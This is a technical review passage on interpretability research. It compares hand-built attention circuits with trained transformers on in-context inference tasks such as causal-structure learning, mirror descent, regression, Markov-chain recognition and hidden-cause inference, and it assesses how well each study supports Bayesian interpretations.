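An exact observer starts each update from its belief after the previous token. A transformer cannot use its last-layer belief this way, because later positions only read activations from earlier layers. If researchers overwrote that belief after the third token, the forecast for the fourth would change, but the belief after the fourth would not. To find a belief that the network updates, they would have to edit an earlier layer and check whether the beliefs at later positions change as Bayes' rule predicts.

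## Trained weights and attention patterns compared with hand-built circuits

Several research groups have built a circuit for a task, trained a transformer on the same task and compared the two. The more of the circuit's design they build into the network before training, the less we can learn from a match about what training finds.

### Inferring which earlier token matters

In a Markov chain, each token depends on the one before it. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) studied more general dependencies in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, but kept them the same in every sequence, so a network could store them in its weights. In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) let the distance back to the relevant token vary between sequences. Wei, Chen, He and Yang (ICLR 2026) went further in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context*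 and drew a separate dependency for every position.

Each prompt in the task contains several finished sequences of equal length and one more to predict. Every position after the first has a "parent", an earlier position chosen at random for each prompt. The parent's token determines the probabilities for the token at that position. All sequences in a prompt share the same parents, and the table of transition probabilities stays the same throughout training. The network can therefore learn the table during training, but it has to infer the parents from the prompt.

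Suppose there are two tokens, A and B. After a parent A, the next token is A with probability 0.8, and after a parent B, it is A with probability 0.3. The third position's parent could be position 1 or position 2. Two finished sequences give the following evidence:

| Sequence | Probability of the third token if the parent is position 1 | If the parent is position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, A | 0.8 | 0.3 |
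| B, A, B | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Posterior | 0.903 | 0.097 |

If the next sequence starts A, B, the posterior predictive gives A a probability of 0.903 × 0.8 + 0.097 × 0.3 = 0.752.

Wei and colleagues prove that a two-layer attention circuit can compute this posterior:

1. The first layer has one head per finished sequence. At each position of the new sequence, every head fetches the token at the same position in its own finished sequence. In the example, position 1 collects A and B, position 2 collects B and A, and position 3 collects A and B.
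2. The second layer compares the tokens collected at position 3 with those collected at each earlier position. Its query-key matrix contains the logarithms of the transition table, repeated in one block per finished sequence. The score for position 1 is therefore ln 0.8 + ln 0.7 = −0.580, and the score for position 2 is ln 0.3 + ln 0.2 = −2.813. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights of 0.903 and 0.097.
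3. The head applies these weights to the tokens of the new sequence, and an output matrix turns the result into a forecast.

The attention weights here are a posterior because each hypothesis is about which position matters. The circuit adds evidence inside the dot product of query and key, which avoids the usual problem of attention averaging evidence instead. However, it needs one head for every finished sequence, so a network built for ten sequences could not use an eleventh.

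The last step is less exact. The output matrix contains log-probabilities, so attention averages the parents' log-probabilities instead of their probabilities before the network applies a softmax. The circuit therefore gives A a probability of 0.763 instead of 0.752. With extreme transition probabilities, even an unlikely parent can badly distort the forecast. Suppose a parent with posterior probability 0.9 makes two tokens equally likely, while the other parent gives the first token a probability of e⁻⁴⁰. The correct forecast for the first token is 0.45, but the circuit gives 0.018. Some entries in the tables used for the experiments are as small as e⁻⁴⁰. Wei and colleagues prove that the forecast is right only in the limit of infinitely many finished sequences, when the posterior is certain.

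### What training found

For the main experiment, Wei and colleagues trained a simplified two-layer transformer on prompts of ten finished sequences, each ten tokens long, with a five-token vocabulary. The network had no MLPs, and it stored each head's output separately instead of adding it to a shared residual stream. The first layer could use only relative positions. The researchers set large parts of the second layer's matrices to zero so its scores could depend only on what the first layer had collected. The network still had to learn which positions to copy from and what the transition table was. The first layer's weights started at random values and the second layer's at zero.

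After 1,024 training steps, seven of the ten first-layer heads copied from the same position in earlier sequences, as in the construction. The second layer had learned the expected blocks for these seven heads, and its output matrix closely matched the transition table.

The attention weights identified the right parents in the paper's displayed examples, but they did not match the posterior closely. Wei and colleagues measured the average negative log of the weight on the true parent, which was 0.952 for the network and 0.348 for the exact posterior, equivalent to geometric mean weights of 0.39 and 0.71. The three unused heads may explain part of the gap, since the seven copying heads can gather evidence from at most seven of the ten sequences.

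The match was much closer when the researchers fixed the first layer to the hand-built version and trained only the rest. To test how well the learned matrix works with other numbers of sequences, they inserted it into the formula for the attention scores, but they did not run the trained network on longer prompts.

To compare the weights, Wei and colleagues trained a single block of the query-key matrix and kept the output matrix fixed. The learned block can differ from the log transition table by a constant in each child token's column, because adding the same number to every entry in the column changes the scores of all possible parents equally, and the softmax cancels the change. They therefore applied a softmax to each column before comparing. With 20 tokens, the absolute differences in a column added up to 0.028 on average, out of a maximum of 2. When they also trained the output matrix,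 for half as many steps, the average rose to 0.137.

Probabilities of e⁻⁵ and e⁻⁴⁰ look almost the same after a column softmax, so the researchers also compared the logarithms directly. They report that over 90% of the entries were within 0.01, but they divided the errors by the norm of the whole table. For tables generated the way theirs were, that norm is roughly 140 with ten tokens and 780 with 50, so an error of 0.01 means about 1.4 nats with ten tokens and 8 with 50. The largest errors were for transitions that almost never happen. These errors probably have little effect on the attention weights, because a single such transition nearly rules out a parent with either the learned or the true logarithm.

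This weight comparison can rule out some rival algorithms that attention patterns cannot. For example, a network could score parents by the transition probability instead of its logarithm. In the two-token example, log probabilities should score parent A above parent B by 0.981 when the child is A, and parent B above parent A by 1.253 when the child is B. If raw probabilities are scaled to match the first difference, the second is also 0.981. Given enough sequences, the rival would still find the true parent in this example, so its attention patterns would look right.

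Wei and colleagues also explain why training moves towards the right parents. If a network starts with equal attention on every candidate and an output matrix that already contains the transition table, the first gradient step raises the true parent's score at least as much as any other. With the two-token table, the push is 0.25 for the true parent and 0.125 for a position two links away. This covers only the first step, so it does not show that training ends at the exact posterior.

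Transformers with absolute position embeddings, and standard ones with MLPs, developed similar attention patterns and came close to the exact posterior in selecting parents. Only four of the standard network's ten first-layer heads clearly showed the copying pattern. The researchers found the expected structure in the second layer of the transformer with absolute positions but could not fully interpret the first. In the simplified network, the second layer's attention is the only route to the output, so it must cause the forecast. A standard transformer has other routes, and testing whether it uses them would require interventions.

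A variant with continuous data shows that an attention pattern is weak evidence that a network computes the posterior. Each token is a vector, equal to a rotated and shrunken copy of its parent's vector plus Gaussian noise. The exact log-likelihood of a candidate parent includes the squared length of that parent's vector, which a dot product between the collected tokens cannot compute. Wei and colleagues prove that the circuit therefore cannot represent the posterior for this task. Yet the trained network's attention still picked out the true parents, and its weights showed the same block structure. The first layer's weights were initialized slightly in the direction of the construction, which helped.

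Wei and colleagues conclude that transformers "can and do implement BMA" (Bayesian model averaging). The numbers support Feder and Urbanke's more cautious description of the result, as a proof that a transformer can implement this procedure and evidence that trained models can approximate it.

### Mirror descent on mixture weights

In the previous task, each position has one fixed parent. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, ICLR 2026) studies sequences in which the parent is chosen at random at each step. Before each new token, the source picks a lag, which is the number of steps to look back, and then draws the new token from a fixed transition table, using the token at that lag. The lag probabilities differ between sequences, and the network has to infer them.

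The exact forecast averages the predictions for each lag, weighted by the posterior mean of that lag's probability. This mean has no simple formula, because nobody observes which lag produced which token. With m lags and n tokens to explain, there are mⁿ possible histories. A cheaper method starts from equal lag probabilities and improves them with one step of mirror descent. Ordinary gradient descent adds a correction to each number, which could make a probability negative. Mirror descent instead multiplies each probability by an exponential and rescales:

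new probability of lag g ∝ old probability × exp(η × gradient for g)

Here η is the learning rate, and the gradient is of the log-likelihood. If all lags start equally likely, the gradient for a lag is m times the sum of its responsibilities. A lag's responsibility for a token is the posterior probability that the lag produced that token.

With the two-token table from before and lags of one or two steps, the sequence A, B, A, B gives:

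| Token | Probability under lag 1 | Under lag 2 | Responsibility of lag 1 | Of lag 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, A | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.273 | 0.727 |
| Fourth, B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.222 | 0.778 |
| Sum | | | 0.495 | 1.505 |

D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that for weak evidence, one step with η = 1/(m + 1) agrees with the Bayesian estimate to first order. In the example, η is 1/3 and the step gives lag 2 a probability of 0.662, compared with an exact posterior mean of 0.655 under a uniform prior. The corresponding forecasts for A are 0.631 and 0.628.

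The approximation gets worse as sequences grow. If the responsibilities average 0.48 and 0.52, the same learning rate gives lag 2 a probability of 0.935 after 100 tokens and more than 0.999 after 300, even if the true probability is far from 1. The learning rate must therefore be inversely proportional to the sequence length. A transformer gets this scaling automatically because attention averages the responsibilities instead of adding them.

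The hand-built circuit has three attention layers. In the first, each token attends to the m tokens before it. The scores are the log transition probabilities, so the attention weights are the responsibilities. The head also records the lag for each weight. The second layer averages each lag's responsibilities over the sequence. The third attends to the last m tokens, with scores proportional to these averages. Its attention weights are the mirror-descent estimate, and the output matrix applies the transition table.

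D'Angelo and Flammarion trained three-layer networks with one head per layer on sequences of 64 to 1,984 tokens. The networks predicted about as accurately as the circuit at every length tested. Both came close to the Bayesian forecast on short sequences and fell behind it on long ones. A network that computed the exact posterior would not fall behind, so this shared shortfall is evidence that the trained networks do not compute it. The comparison favors the circuit somewhat, because the researchers chose its learning rate separately for each length.

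The agreement also extends to the network's internals. The attention patterns had the same structure in all three layers, and the first layer's score matrix closely matched the transition table. For a deeper, five-layer transformer, D'Angelo and Flammarion compared only performance. It predicted about as well as two steps of mirror descent, and sometimes better on long sequences. They say this does not show that the network takes two such steps.

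All of these networks had only attention layers. The researchers trained them on squared error, counting only the last prediction in each sequence. They left out the final softmax because the circuit outputs probabilities directly, and a softmax would require an MLP to take logarithms first. The MLP would make the intermediate steps harder to identify, so they left networks with MLPs and ordinary log loss to future work.

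This design also favours mirror descent over other methods. Expectation-maximisation, a standard method for such problems, uses the same responsibilities, but its first step takes their average as the new estimate. In the example, this gives lag 2 a probability of 0.753. A network would have to take the logarithm of the average before the third layer's softmax could produce this estimate, which is difficult without an MLP. D'Angelo and Flammarion describe expectation-maximisation but do not compare the trained networks with it. A network with MLPs might learn expectation-maximisation, or something closer to the exact posterior.

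### Gradient descent and ridge regression

The best-known comparisons between trained and hand-built weights concern linear regression. Von Oswald and colleagues, who proved that a linear attention layer can perform a step of gradient descent, also trained such layers on random regression problems. A single trained layer had the same loss as one gradient step with the best fixed learning rate, and its predictions were nearly identical. Both sets of predictions changed in nearly the same way when the query input changed, and the two methods also behaved alike on inputs outside the training range. After correcting for differences in scale, they could average the trained and hand-built weights and get a network that worked just as well.

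The match is very close, but the architecture allows few alternatives. Every term that helps a single linear attention layer predict the target adds up the products of inputs and targets, then compares the sum with the query through a fixed matrix. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the best such matrix is a multiple of the identity, and that multiple is the learning rate. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma prove the corresponding optimality result in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2024). Training therefore found the best function available to the layer, but the experiment does not show that a network with other options would learn gradient descent.

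Deeper networks can perform a wider range of computations, and they did better than plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues found that these networks matched GD++, a variant of gradient descent that also rescales the inputs at each layer. This match is weaker evidence, because they proposed GD++ to explain the improvement and fitted its parameters.

Akyürek and colleagues used more conventional transformers, with softmax attention and MLPs, and compared their predictions with those of several textbook algorithms. On data without noise, large networks closely matched ordinary least squares. On noisy data they matched ridge regression, and the penalty that fitted best was the ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance, as Bayes' rule requires. A network that ignored the prior would have matched least squares at every noise level. Shallow networks were closer to a single step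 of gradient descent.

But many algorithms can compute ridge regression. Enough steps of gradient descent on the penalised loss give the same answer as inverting the matrix, so comparing final predictions cannot show which method the model uses. Akyürek and colleagues therefore also probed the activations. They recovered the estimated weights and the sums of products of inputs and targets from the late layers, but only with nonlinear probes. Since nearly every regression method uses these quantities, the result does little to identify the algorithm, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

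The speed at which successive layers approach the answer is more informative. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* compares the predictions available after each layer with the steps of gradient descent and of an iterative form of Newton's method. If each step of gradient descent leaves 90% of the error in some direction, 3.4% is left after 32 steps. Newton's method squares the remaining fraction at each iteration, so it gets from 90% to 3.4% in five iterations. The trained transformers improved at a rate similar to Newton's method, with each middle layer making about as much progress as three iterations.

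This is good evidence against plain gradient descent in these networks. It does not establish that they run Newton's method, because the paper's construction needs about one layer per iteration and the trained networks must be doing something more efficient. The disagreement with von Oswald and colleagues is also smaller than it may seem, since GD++ already uses information about curvature.

### Do these results apply to pretrained language models?

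Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) doubt that language models learn in context by gradient descent. In *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, they point out that the regression networks were trained on in-context learning itself, using millions of regression prompts, whereas language models learn to predict ordinary text and in-context learning emerges as a by-product. They also argue that the hand-built weight matrices have properties, such as many zero entries, that the matrices of real language models lack.

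Shen and colleagues also object that language models are sensitive to the order of examples, whereas a gradient step on a whole set of examples is not, because it adds up their contributions. They also compared putting examples in the prompt of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, with training the model for a few steps on the same examples. The two methods changed the model's output probabilities differently, and the differences varied with the dataset and the number of examples. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis.

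Defenders of the gradient-descent account can answer some of these objections. The one about zero entries is weak, because rewriting a circuit in other coordinates of the residual stream can leave its matrices with few zeros without changing the function it computes. There is also some evidence that the special training format is unnecessary. D'Angelo and Flammarion cite work by Sander and colleagues (2024) in which transformers that predicted each next element of a linear sequence learned to take a gradient step.

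The LLaMA experiment also tests a different hypothesis from the one that von Oswald and colleagues proposed. Ordinary training changes the weights of the whole language model, whereas the gradient step in their construction updates a small linear model that exists only implicitly in the activations. Even if such a step took place, examples in a prompt could have very different effects from ordinary training. However, nobody has specified the implicit model for a prompt about, say, the sentiment of film reviews, so there is no prediction to test in such cases. The objection about order is harder to answer, and it applies equally to exact Bayesian inference that treats the order of examples as irrelevant.

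Comparisons in language models also need an untrained baseline. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined earlier reports that in-context learning and gradient descent change a language model's activations in similar ways. Untrained models, which cannot learn in context, reached comparable similarity scores. The paper also noted that ordinary gradient descent lets later layers influence the updates of earlier ones, which cannot happen while a transformer reads a prompt. A version of gradient descent without this influence resembled in-context learning more closely.

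## Circuits traced by intervention in small models

Researchers can start from a trained network rather than a hand-built circuit. They find out which connections the network's predictions depend on, then change those connections. The most complete studies of this kind use transformers small enough to examine connection by connection, and several are about Markov chains.

### Four strategies for Markov chains

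Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on sequences with a vocabulary of two or three tokens, each sequence generated by a new random Markov chain. The networks learned in three stages. At first they gave every token the same probability. They soon learned to predict tokens according to how often each had occurred in the prompt, and stayed close to this strategy for a long time. Then the loss dropped suddenly as they began to count which tokens had followed the current one. By that point, the attention patterns in both layers matched those of a statistical induction head. One-layer transformers never reached the third stage.

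The simpler strategy, predicting from single-token frequencies, seems to have delayed the better one, counting pairs. One chain might repeat the current token with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. Both produce their two tokens equally often in the long run, so single-token frequencies can't distinguish them. When Edelman and colleagues trained networks on chains with uninformative frequencies, the networks learned to count pairs much faster, even when tested on the original chains. This experiment changed the training data, not the trained circuit. The evidence for the circuit itself is that the attention patterns and predictions look as expected.

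These networks could not memorise any chains, because they never saw the same one twice. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, mapped what happens when the training data come from a fixed list of K chains. Depending on K and the amount of training, a two-layer transformer uses one of four strategies:

| | From single-token frequencies | From pairs of neighbouring tokens |
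|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the prompt alone | Predict each token as often as it has occurred | Predict each token as often as it has followed the current one |
| Recognise a stored chain | Infer the chain from token frequencies, then use its transition probabilities | Infer the chain from pairs, then use its transition probabilities |

Gibson and colleagues reproduced this map and traced the circuit behind each strategy. They trained networks on lists of 8 to 1,024 chains, with sequences of 256 tokens. Each chain has uniformly random transition probabilities between ten tokens. Each network is a transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream and two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP.

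They wrote each strategy as a Bayesian predictor. The pair-counting predictor uses a pseudo-count of 1 for each of the ten tokens. The pair-based recognition predictor is the exact posterior predictive for the training list, so it has the lowest possible training loss. With 128 chains, it comes close to its best performance after about 100 tokens, whereas pair counting needs about 10,000 to do comparably well.

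Early in training, every network predicted from single-token frequencies. With few chains, the networks then learned to recognise stored chains, first from single tokens and gradually from pairs. With more chains, they abruptly began counting pairs. Many of these networks later switched to recognising chains, so their generalisation was transient, as also happens in regression.

### Cutting one connection at a time

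The input to each component is a sum of earlier outputs, and Gibson and colleagues treated each term of this sum as a separate connection. They also separated the queries, keys and values of the attention heads, which gave 23 connections in total. The tracing had four steps:

1. Run the network on 512 sequences and record the vector that each connection carries.
2. Replace the vector on one connection with its average over the sequences, and measure the KL divergence between the old and new predictions.
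3. Keep the connections whose normalised effect exceeds 0.25.
4. Cut all the others at once, then test whether adding or removing single connections improves the remaining circuit.

The fourth step can catch parallel connections that single ablations miss, and it led to small corrections in three of the four circuits.

The two circuits that use single-token frequencies both average the tokens in the prompt in the first attention layer. The circuit that estimates from the prompt alone then uses the first MLP to turn this average directly into a forecast, and the current token has almost no influence. The circuit that recognises a chain uses both MLPs to combine the average with the current token.

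The two pair-based circuits also share their first step, in which the first attention layer fetches the previous token, but they differ in the second attention layer. In the pair-counting circuit, this layer does the same matching as a statistical induction head. The hand-built version of that head reads the tokens and their copied predecessors directly, whereas in the trained network the second layer's queries, keys and values come mainly from the first MLP, which has already transformed each pair. The second MLP then converts the result into logits.

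In the chain-recognition circuit, the second attention layer does no matching. It spreads its attention over almost the whole sequence and averages the first MLP's outputs. If λ is the vector that the MLP produces for a pair of neighbouring tokens, the circuit computes

φ = (1/n) Σ λ(previous token, token)

forecast = ψ(current token, φ)

where n is the number of pairs and ψ is the function computed by the second MLP. Gibson and colleagues call φ a task vector, an activation that summarises which task the prompt sets.

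The first MLP is essential here because averaging λ over pairs can lose the evidence for one chain over the other unless λ is a nonlinear function of the pair. The sequences A A A A B B B B A and A B A B A B A B A each contain eight pairs, and in both, A is the first token of four pairs and the second token of four. If λ added a vector for the first token to a vector for the second, the two averages would be identical. Yet the first sequence has six repeats and two changes, which favours the sticky chain by (6 − 2) × 2.197 = 8.79 in log-odds, while the second has eight changes, which favours the alternating chain by 17.58.

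Gibson and colleagues traced the chain-recognition circuit in networks with 32 chains and the counting circuit in networks with 1,024, and the circuits reproduced much of those networks' original behaviour. In networks with 64 and 128 chains, however, the recognition circuit did poorly by itself, and each added connection helped only a little. Gibson and colleagues suggest that these networks keep the same basic structure but have extra dependencies between components. They associate this complication with networks above the first threshold, at about 94 chains, although it already appears at 64. The diagram of the recognition circuit is therefore most trustworthy for small lists of chains.

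### What the task vector contains

The strongest evidence about the task vector comes from patching. Gibson and colleagues ran the network on a sequence from chain A and saved the second attention layer's output at every position. They then ran it on a sequence from chain B, replacing that layer's output at each position with the saved one. The network applied chain A's transition probabilities to the current token in the chain B sequence.

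This result rules out two alternatives. If the vector had contained a finished prediction, the patched network would have predicted what should follow the current token in A's sequence. An induction head's output would have failed in a similar way, because it describes what followed that particular token. The patch also worked with 64 and 128 chains, where the traced circuit was not enough on its own. A similar patch worked on the circuit that recognises chains from single tokens.

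The patch cannot show how the vector encodes the chain's identity. A vector of pair frequencies would pass the same test if the second MLP computed the chain's identity from them. Gibson and colleagues acknowledge this and use two further analyses to narrow the possibilities.

They first estimated the mutual information between the task vector and the chain, which measures how much the vector reduces uncertainty about which chain produced the sequence. Over training, it rose towards log₂ K bits, the amount needed to identify one of K chains. The estimate assumes sequences of 128 tokens, which would usually leave an ideal observer almost certain of the chain. High mutual information at that length shows that the chain can be identified from the vector, but doesn't show much about how the network represents cases where the chain is still uncertain.

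Gibson and colleagues then trained two linear decoders on the task vector, one to identify the chain and one to recover the pair frequencies. They also created vectors optimised for each purpose and scored the network's vectors against them. For each quantity, a score of 0 means that the network's vectors match those optimised for that quantity, and a score of 1 means that they match those optimised for the other. The network's vectors scored below 1 for chain identity, provided that the number of chains was small enough for the width of the network, but never did so for pair frequencies. They conclude that the task vector represents the posterior over chains.

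This conclusion is plausible but goes further than the test can support. The decoder learned to name the correct chain, and nobody compared its probabilities with the exact posterior. With longer lists, the vectors passed neither benchmark. The comparison between decoders was also uneven, because the identity decoder used sequences from training chains while the frequency decoder used sequences from new ones. Recording the statistics of new chains would do little to help a network that has learned to recognise a fixed list.

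### Certainty and the length of the prompt

A more basic reason φ cannot be the complete posterior is that, like the average in the hand-built circuit for two coins, it does not record how much evidence went into it. A later component would have to supply the number of pairs.

Gibson and colleagues show one way certainty could grow without a count. Among sequences from the same chain, the variance of the task vector falls in proportion to 1/n, so longer prompts produce vectors closer to the one typical of the chain. If the second MLP gives confident forecasts when the vector is near a typical one and less confident forecasts when it lies between two, the network's forecasts will become more confident as the prompt grows. But two prompts with the same average would get the same forecast, whatever their lengths. Their description of the recognition circuit includes no way for the second MLP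 to obtain the count.

A decoder could estimate the count indirectly, because a short prompt contains only a few of the 100 possible pairs and its average therefore looks different from that of a long prompt. This clue is absent, for example, when the prompt is a single token repeated. The network has no start token, and its rotary position encoding changes the attention scores between positions but not the values that attention averages. Every position in such a prompt therefore has the same value vector, and any weighted average of these vectors is that same vector. The same holds in the second layer, so the network must make the same prediction after one A as after a hundred. The pair-counting predictor gives another A a probability of 0.1 after one A, 0.182 after two and 0.917 after a hundred, so no setting of the weights in this architecture can match it on such prompts.

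Training probably does little to correct errors of this kind. With these random chains, each new token raises the log-odds of the true chain over any given rival by 0.9 on average, so an ideal observer of a short list can usually identify the chain within the first few dozen of the 256 tokens. After that, the exact count hardly matters. The patching experiments also do not test whether the network uses a count, because they swapped task vectors between matching positions. Moving a vector from the tenth position to the 200th would be more informative, because the forecast should become more confident if the second MLP gets the length from a source other than the vector.

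### The threshold near 94 chains

Gibson and colleagues found that an induction head formed during training only if the list had more than about 94 chains, and that this boundary was sharp. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains from different random starting weights, some formed the head early and the rest did not form it within 50,000 steps.

They explain the threshold as a race between two circuits. Suppose the network's probability for the correct next token is a mixture

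p = g a + (1 − g) b

where a is the probability from the induction head, b the one from a circuit that recognises chains, and g the weight on the induction head. With log loss, training changes g in proportion to (a − b)/p, so the weight moves towards whichever circuit currently predicts better. The same weight also scales how strongly training improves each circuit. A small early lead can therefore decide the outcome, even if the other circuit would be better in the end. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, whereas the induction head takes about the same time to form. The threshold is the number of chains at which the induction head starts to win.

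Two experiments support this account. In the first, Gibson and colleagues made the first layer learn to attend to the previous token at a tenth of the normal rate, and the threshold roughly doubled. In the second, they gave the second MLP the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorisation, and the threshold rose about tenfold. The first experiment is the cleaner test because it changes only the speed of learning, not the functions the network can compute. The second also removes the need to infer the chain.

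The induction head forms abruptly because its two parts, copying the previous token in the first layer and matching that copy in the second, are of little use without each other. Gibson and colleagues analysed this in a simplified transformer with one parameter for each part. They found that weak patterns in the data start both parameters growing. For example, a random chain with ten tokens returns to the same token after two steps with an average probability of about 0.108, just above 0.1, so training pushes the first layer slightly toward attending to the previous token. When they removed this pattern by resampling the second-to-last token, the first layer's parameter grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it, as their theory predicts. Once both parameters are large enough, the softmax sharpens attention and the loss drops.

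The theory predicts how the waiting time depends on sequence length in networks that use a simpler position encoding and plain gradient descent, but the prediction fails with rotary encoding, which the main network uses.

### The threshold near 7,000 chains

Above the first threshold, networks count pairs for a while and then begin to memorise, and this wait gets longer as the list grows. Gibson and colleagues fitted the waiting time with a formula proportional to 1/(K₂ − K)², and estimated K₂ at about 7,000 chains. According to the formula, a network trained on 4,000 chains waits four times as long as one trained on 1,000, and a network trained on more than 7,000 never switches. A separate estimate of K₂ came from the share of chains that each network eventually memorises. This share begins to fall at around 256 chains, and a straight line through the results reaches zero at about 5,000.

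Both figures are extrapolations, and Gibson and colleagues present the threshold as a hypothesis. A network that has not switched might still do so with more training. The same question is unresolved for the threshold in regression.

They attributed the limit to the network's capacity and tested this in a simplified model of the recognition circuit. The model receives the pairs directly, averages their embeddings and decodes the average. Giving the decoding MLP two hidden layers instead of one raised the threshold from about 100 chains to between 1,000 and 10,000, while adding a layer to the encoding MLP made almost no difference. The size of the task vector also mattered. So, at least in this model, storing the transition probabilities of all the chains and retrieving the right ones is harder than recognising the chain.

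Like the stripped-down model, full transformers can generalise by averaging pairs. Gibson and colleagues trained transformers whose second attention layer could only attend uniformly, which rules out an induction head. These networks still went through all four phases when the residual stream had about 100 dimensions, enough to represent every pair.

### Inferring a hidden cause

Mohammadpour and Franke studied a common-cause task with at most two pieces of evidence, which makes it easier to see how a network tracks the number of pieces. Each cause and its two effects belong to one of three contexts. Each context has its own tokens and its own probability that an effect matches its cause (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9). Each of the 45 transformers has 4,051 parameters, two layers, one attention head per layer and a 16-dimensional residual stream.

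The circuit starts with the token embeddings. In each context, one part of an embedding identifies the variable (the cause, the first effect or the second effect), and a smaller part identifies its value. The embeddings of a variable's two values are farther apart in contexts where effects are more reliable, so they already reflect the strength of the evidence.

One attention layer then combines the tokens. Its attention depends only on position, not on what the tokens are. Together with the skip connection, which carries the current token's vector past the attention layer unchanged, it gives both tokens nearly equal weight. Each contributes between 0.54 and 0.57 of what it would contribute alone, so the result is close to an average. Along one direction of the residual stream, which Mohammadpour and Franke call the belief coordinate, this average records which value of the cause the effects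 favour. In the context where effects match their cause 80% of the time, it compares with the exact posterior as follows:

| Effects seen | Exact log-odds of the favoured value | Belief coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.386 | 1 |
| Two that agree | 2.773 | 1 |
| Two that disagree | 0 | 0 |

The coordinate points in the right direction, but because it is an average, it is the same for one effect as for two that agree. A later step has to double it.

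Most of this amplification comes from the final LayerNorm, a normalisation step just before the output. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, so if a vector shrinks overall, any part that has not shrunk becomes larger. Here, the part of the embeddings that identifies the variable shrinks. After centring, the three variables' vectors sum to zero, so the average of any two is minus half the third. If the three vectors have length 1, a second token reduces the length of this part from 1 to 0.5, while the belief coordinate remains at 1. If nothing else contributed to the vector's length, LayerNorm would double the belief, as Bayes' rule requires.

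In the trained networks, other parts of the vector also contribute, and other components supply some of the amplification. The mechanism also depends on the task. With ten variables at equal angles to one another, the average of two would have a length of 0.667, and LayerNorm would multiply the belief by only 1.5. The networks use this mechanism to count to two, and it may not work for longer prompts.

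### Changing the belief

To test whether the forecasts for the cause and the second effect move together, Mohammadpour and Franke added and subtracted evidence along the belief coordinate just after the attention layer. The test is demanding because the relation between the two forecasts is curved. If effects match their cause 80% of the time, even an edit that makes the cause certain must not push the second effect's probability above 0.8. The networks followed the curve over the whole range of edits, and most closely in the context where effects match their cause 90% of the time.

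The experiment also tested whether LayerNorm amplifies the belief after a second effect. If it does, the same edit should have a larger impact after two effects than after one. The impact was larger, and the ratio between the two impacts was close to the amplification measured without any edit. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, which explains both the networks' normal behaviour and their response to the edits.

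To find which attention layer performs the computation, the researchers patched each layer's output between prompts that differed only in their last token. The first layer mattered in 31 networks and the second in the remaining 14, and in each network the other layer contributed almost nothing. Training therefore produced similar computations in different layers, so searching only one layer would have missed the circuit in many of the networks.

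Even the active layer accounted for only part of the difference between the prompts. Patching the skip connection alone reproduced 0.469 of the difference, and the two together accounted for all of it. This is expected because the prompts differed in the current token, whose vector reaches the later components without attention. Attention is needed only for evidence from earlier tokens.

The mechanism transferred to cases left out of training, with the direction of the evidence preserved well but its amount only partly. In one context per network, Mohammadpour and Franke removed the cause from training whenever it came after both effects. The networks still predicted that the cause would come next, and the belief coordinate was indistinguishable from that in the other contexts. But their log-odds after two agreeing effects were too low, because the vector entering the final LayerNorm shrank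 by only 67% as much as in the trained contexts. This shortfall came from many small misalignments between components, not from any single component.

Mohammadpour and Franke call the mechanism genuine Bayesian inference for this task. The interventions largely justify that description, with two qualifications. First, Mohammadpour and Franke kept the version of each network whose predictions were closest to the exact Bayesian ones on validation data, which favours networks that look Bayesian. Second, the hidden cause is also one of the tokens that the networks learn to predict, so training directly rewards them for producing its log-odds. A task whose hidden cause never appears in the text would be a harder test.

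### Comparison with the hand-built circuits

Several steps of the hand-built circuits have counterparts in the trained networks:

| Step | Pair counting | Chain recognition | Hidden cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode the evidence | Attention fetches the previous token, first MLP transforms the pair | Attention fetches the previous token, first MLP transforms the pair | Token embeddings |
| Combine it | Attention averages over matching positions | Attention averages over almost all positions | Attention and the skip connection give both tokens similar weight |
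| Account for its amount | Not identified | Not identified | Mainly the final LayerNorm |
| Produce the forecast | Second MLP | Second MLP, using the current token | Final linear map and softmax |

The attention patterns agree best with the predicted signatures. In both layers, the induction head attends to the positions that researchers had predicted before Gibson and colleagues traced it. The signature for chain recognition also fits, but it was derived from this circuit, so the match does not confirm it. Neither result tests the more specific numerical signatures. Cutting a connection can show that an induction head matters, but not that changing one of N matches moves the forecast by 1/N. Exchanging whole task vectors cannot show that one additional pair changes the log-odds of two chains by the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. The experiments on hidden causes come closer to testing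 such numerical predictions, because they change the belief by known amounts and compare the results with Bayes' rule.

No one has found an explicit list of hypotheses and their probabilities in the chain-recognition circuit. The simplest hand-built design stores one log-likelihood per hypothesis in the residual stream. The trained network has 128 chains to distinguish but only 64 dimensions, so it cannot give each chain its own coordinate and must compress the evidence. The second MLP must also combine the inferred chain with the current token, and how it does this remains unexplained. It might compute a posterior and average the chains' predictions, or it might map task vectors to predictions in some other way that gives similar results.

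In all of these circuits, attention only moves information between positions and averages it. In chain recognition, the first MLP makes the average informative and the second turns it into a forecast. The depth of the second MLP largely determines how many chains the stripped-down model can handle. In the hidden-cause networks, LayerNorm provides most of the adjustment for a second piece of evidence. Many hand-built circuits leave out normalisation, so a search based on their weights alone would miss this mechanism.

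Neither study tests how a network represents unequal prior probabilities of its latent tasks. The K chains were equally likely, as were the two values of the cause, so the log prior was the same for every hypothesis and the networks did not need to represent it. Training the same networks with some chains more common than others would show whether they add the log prior once, as Bayes' rule requires, or again with every token.

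## Attention heads and internal geometry in pretrained language models

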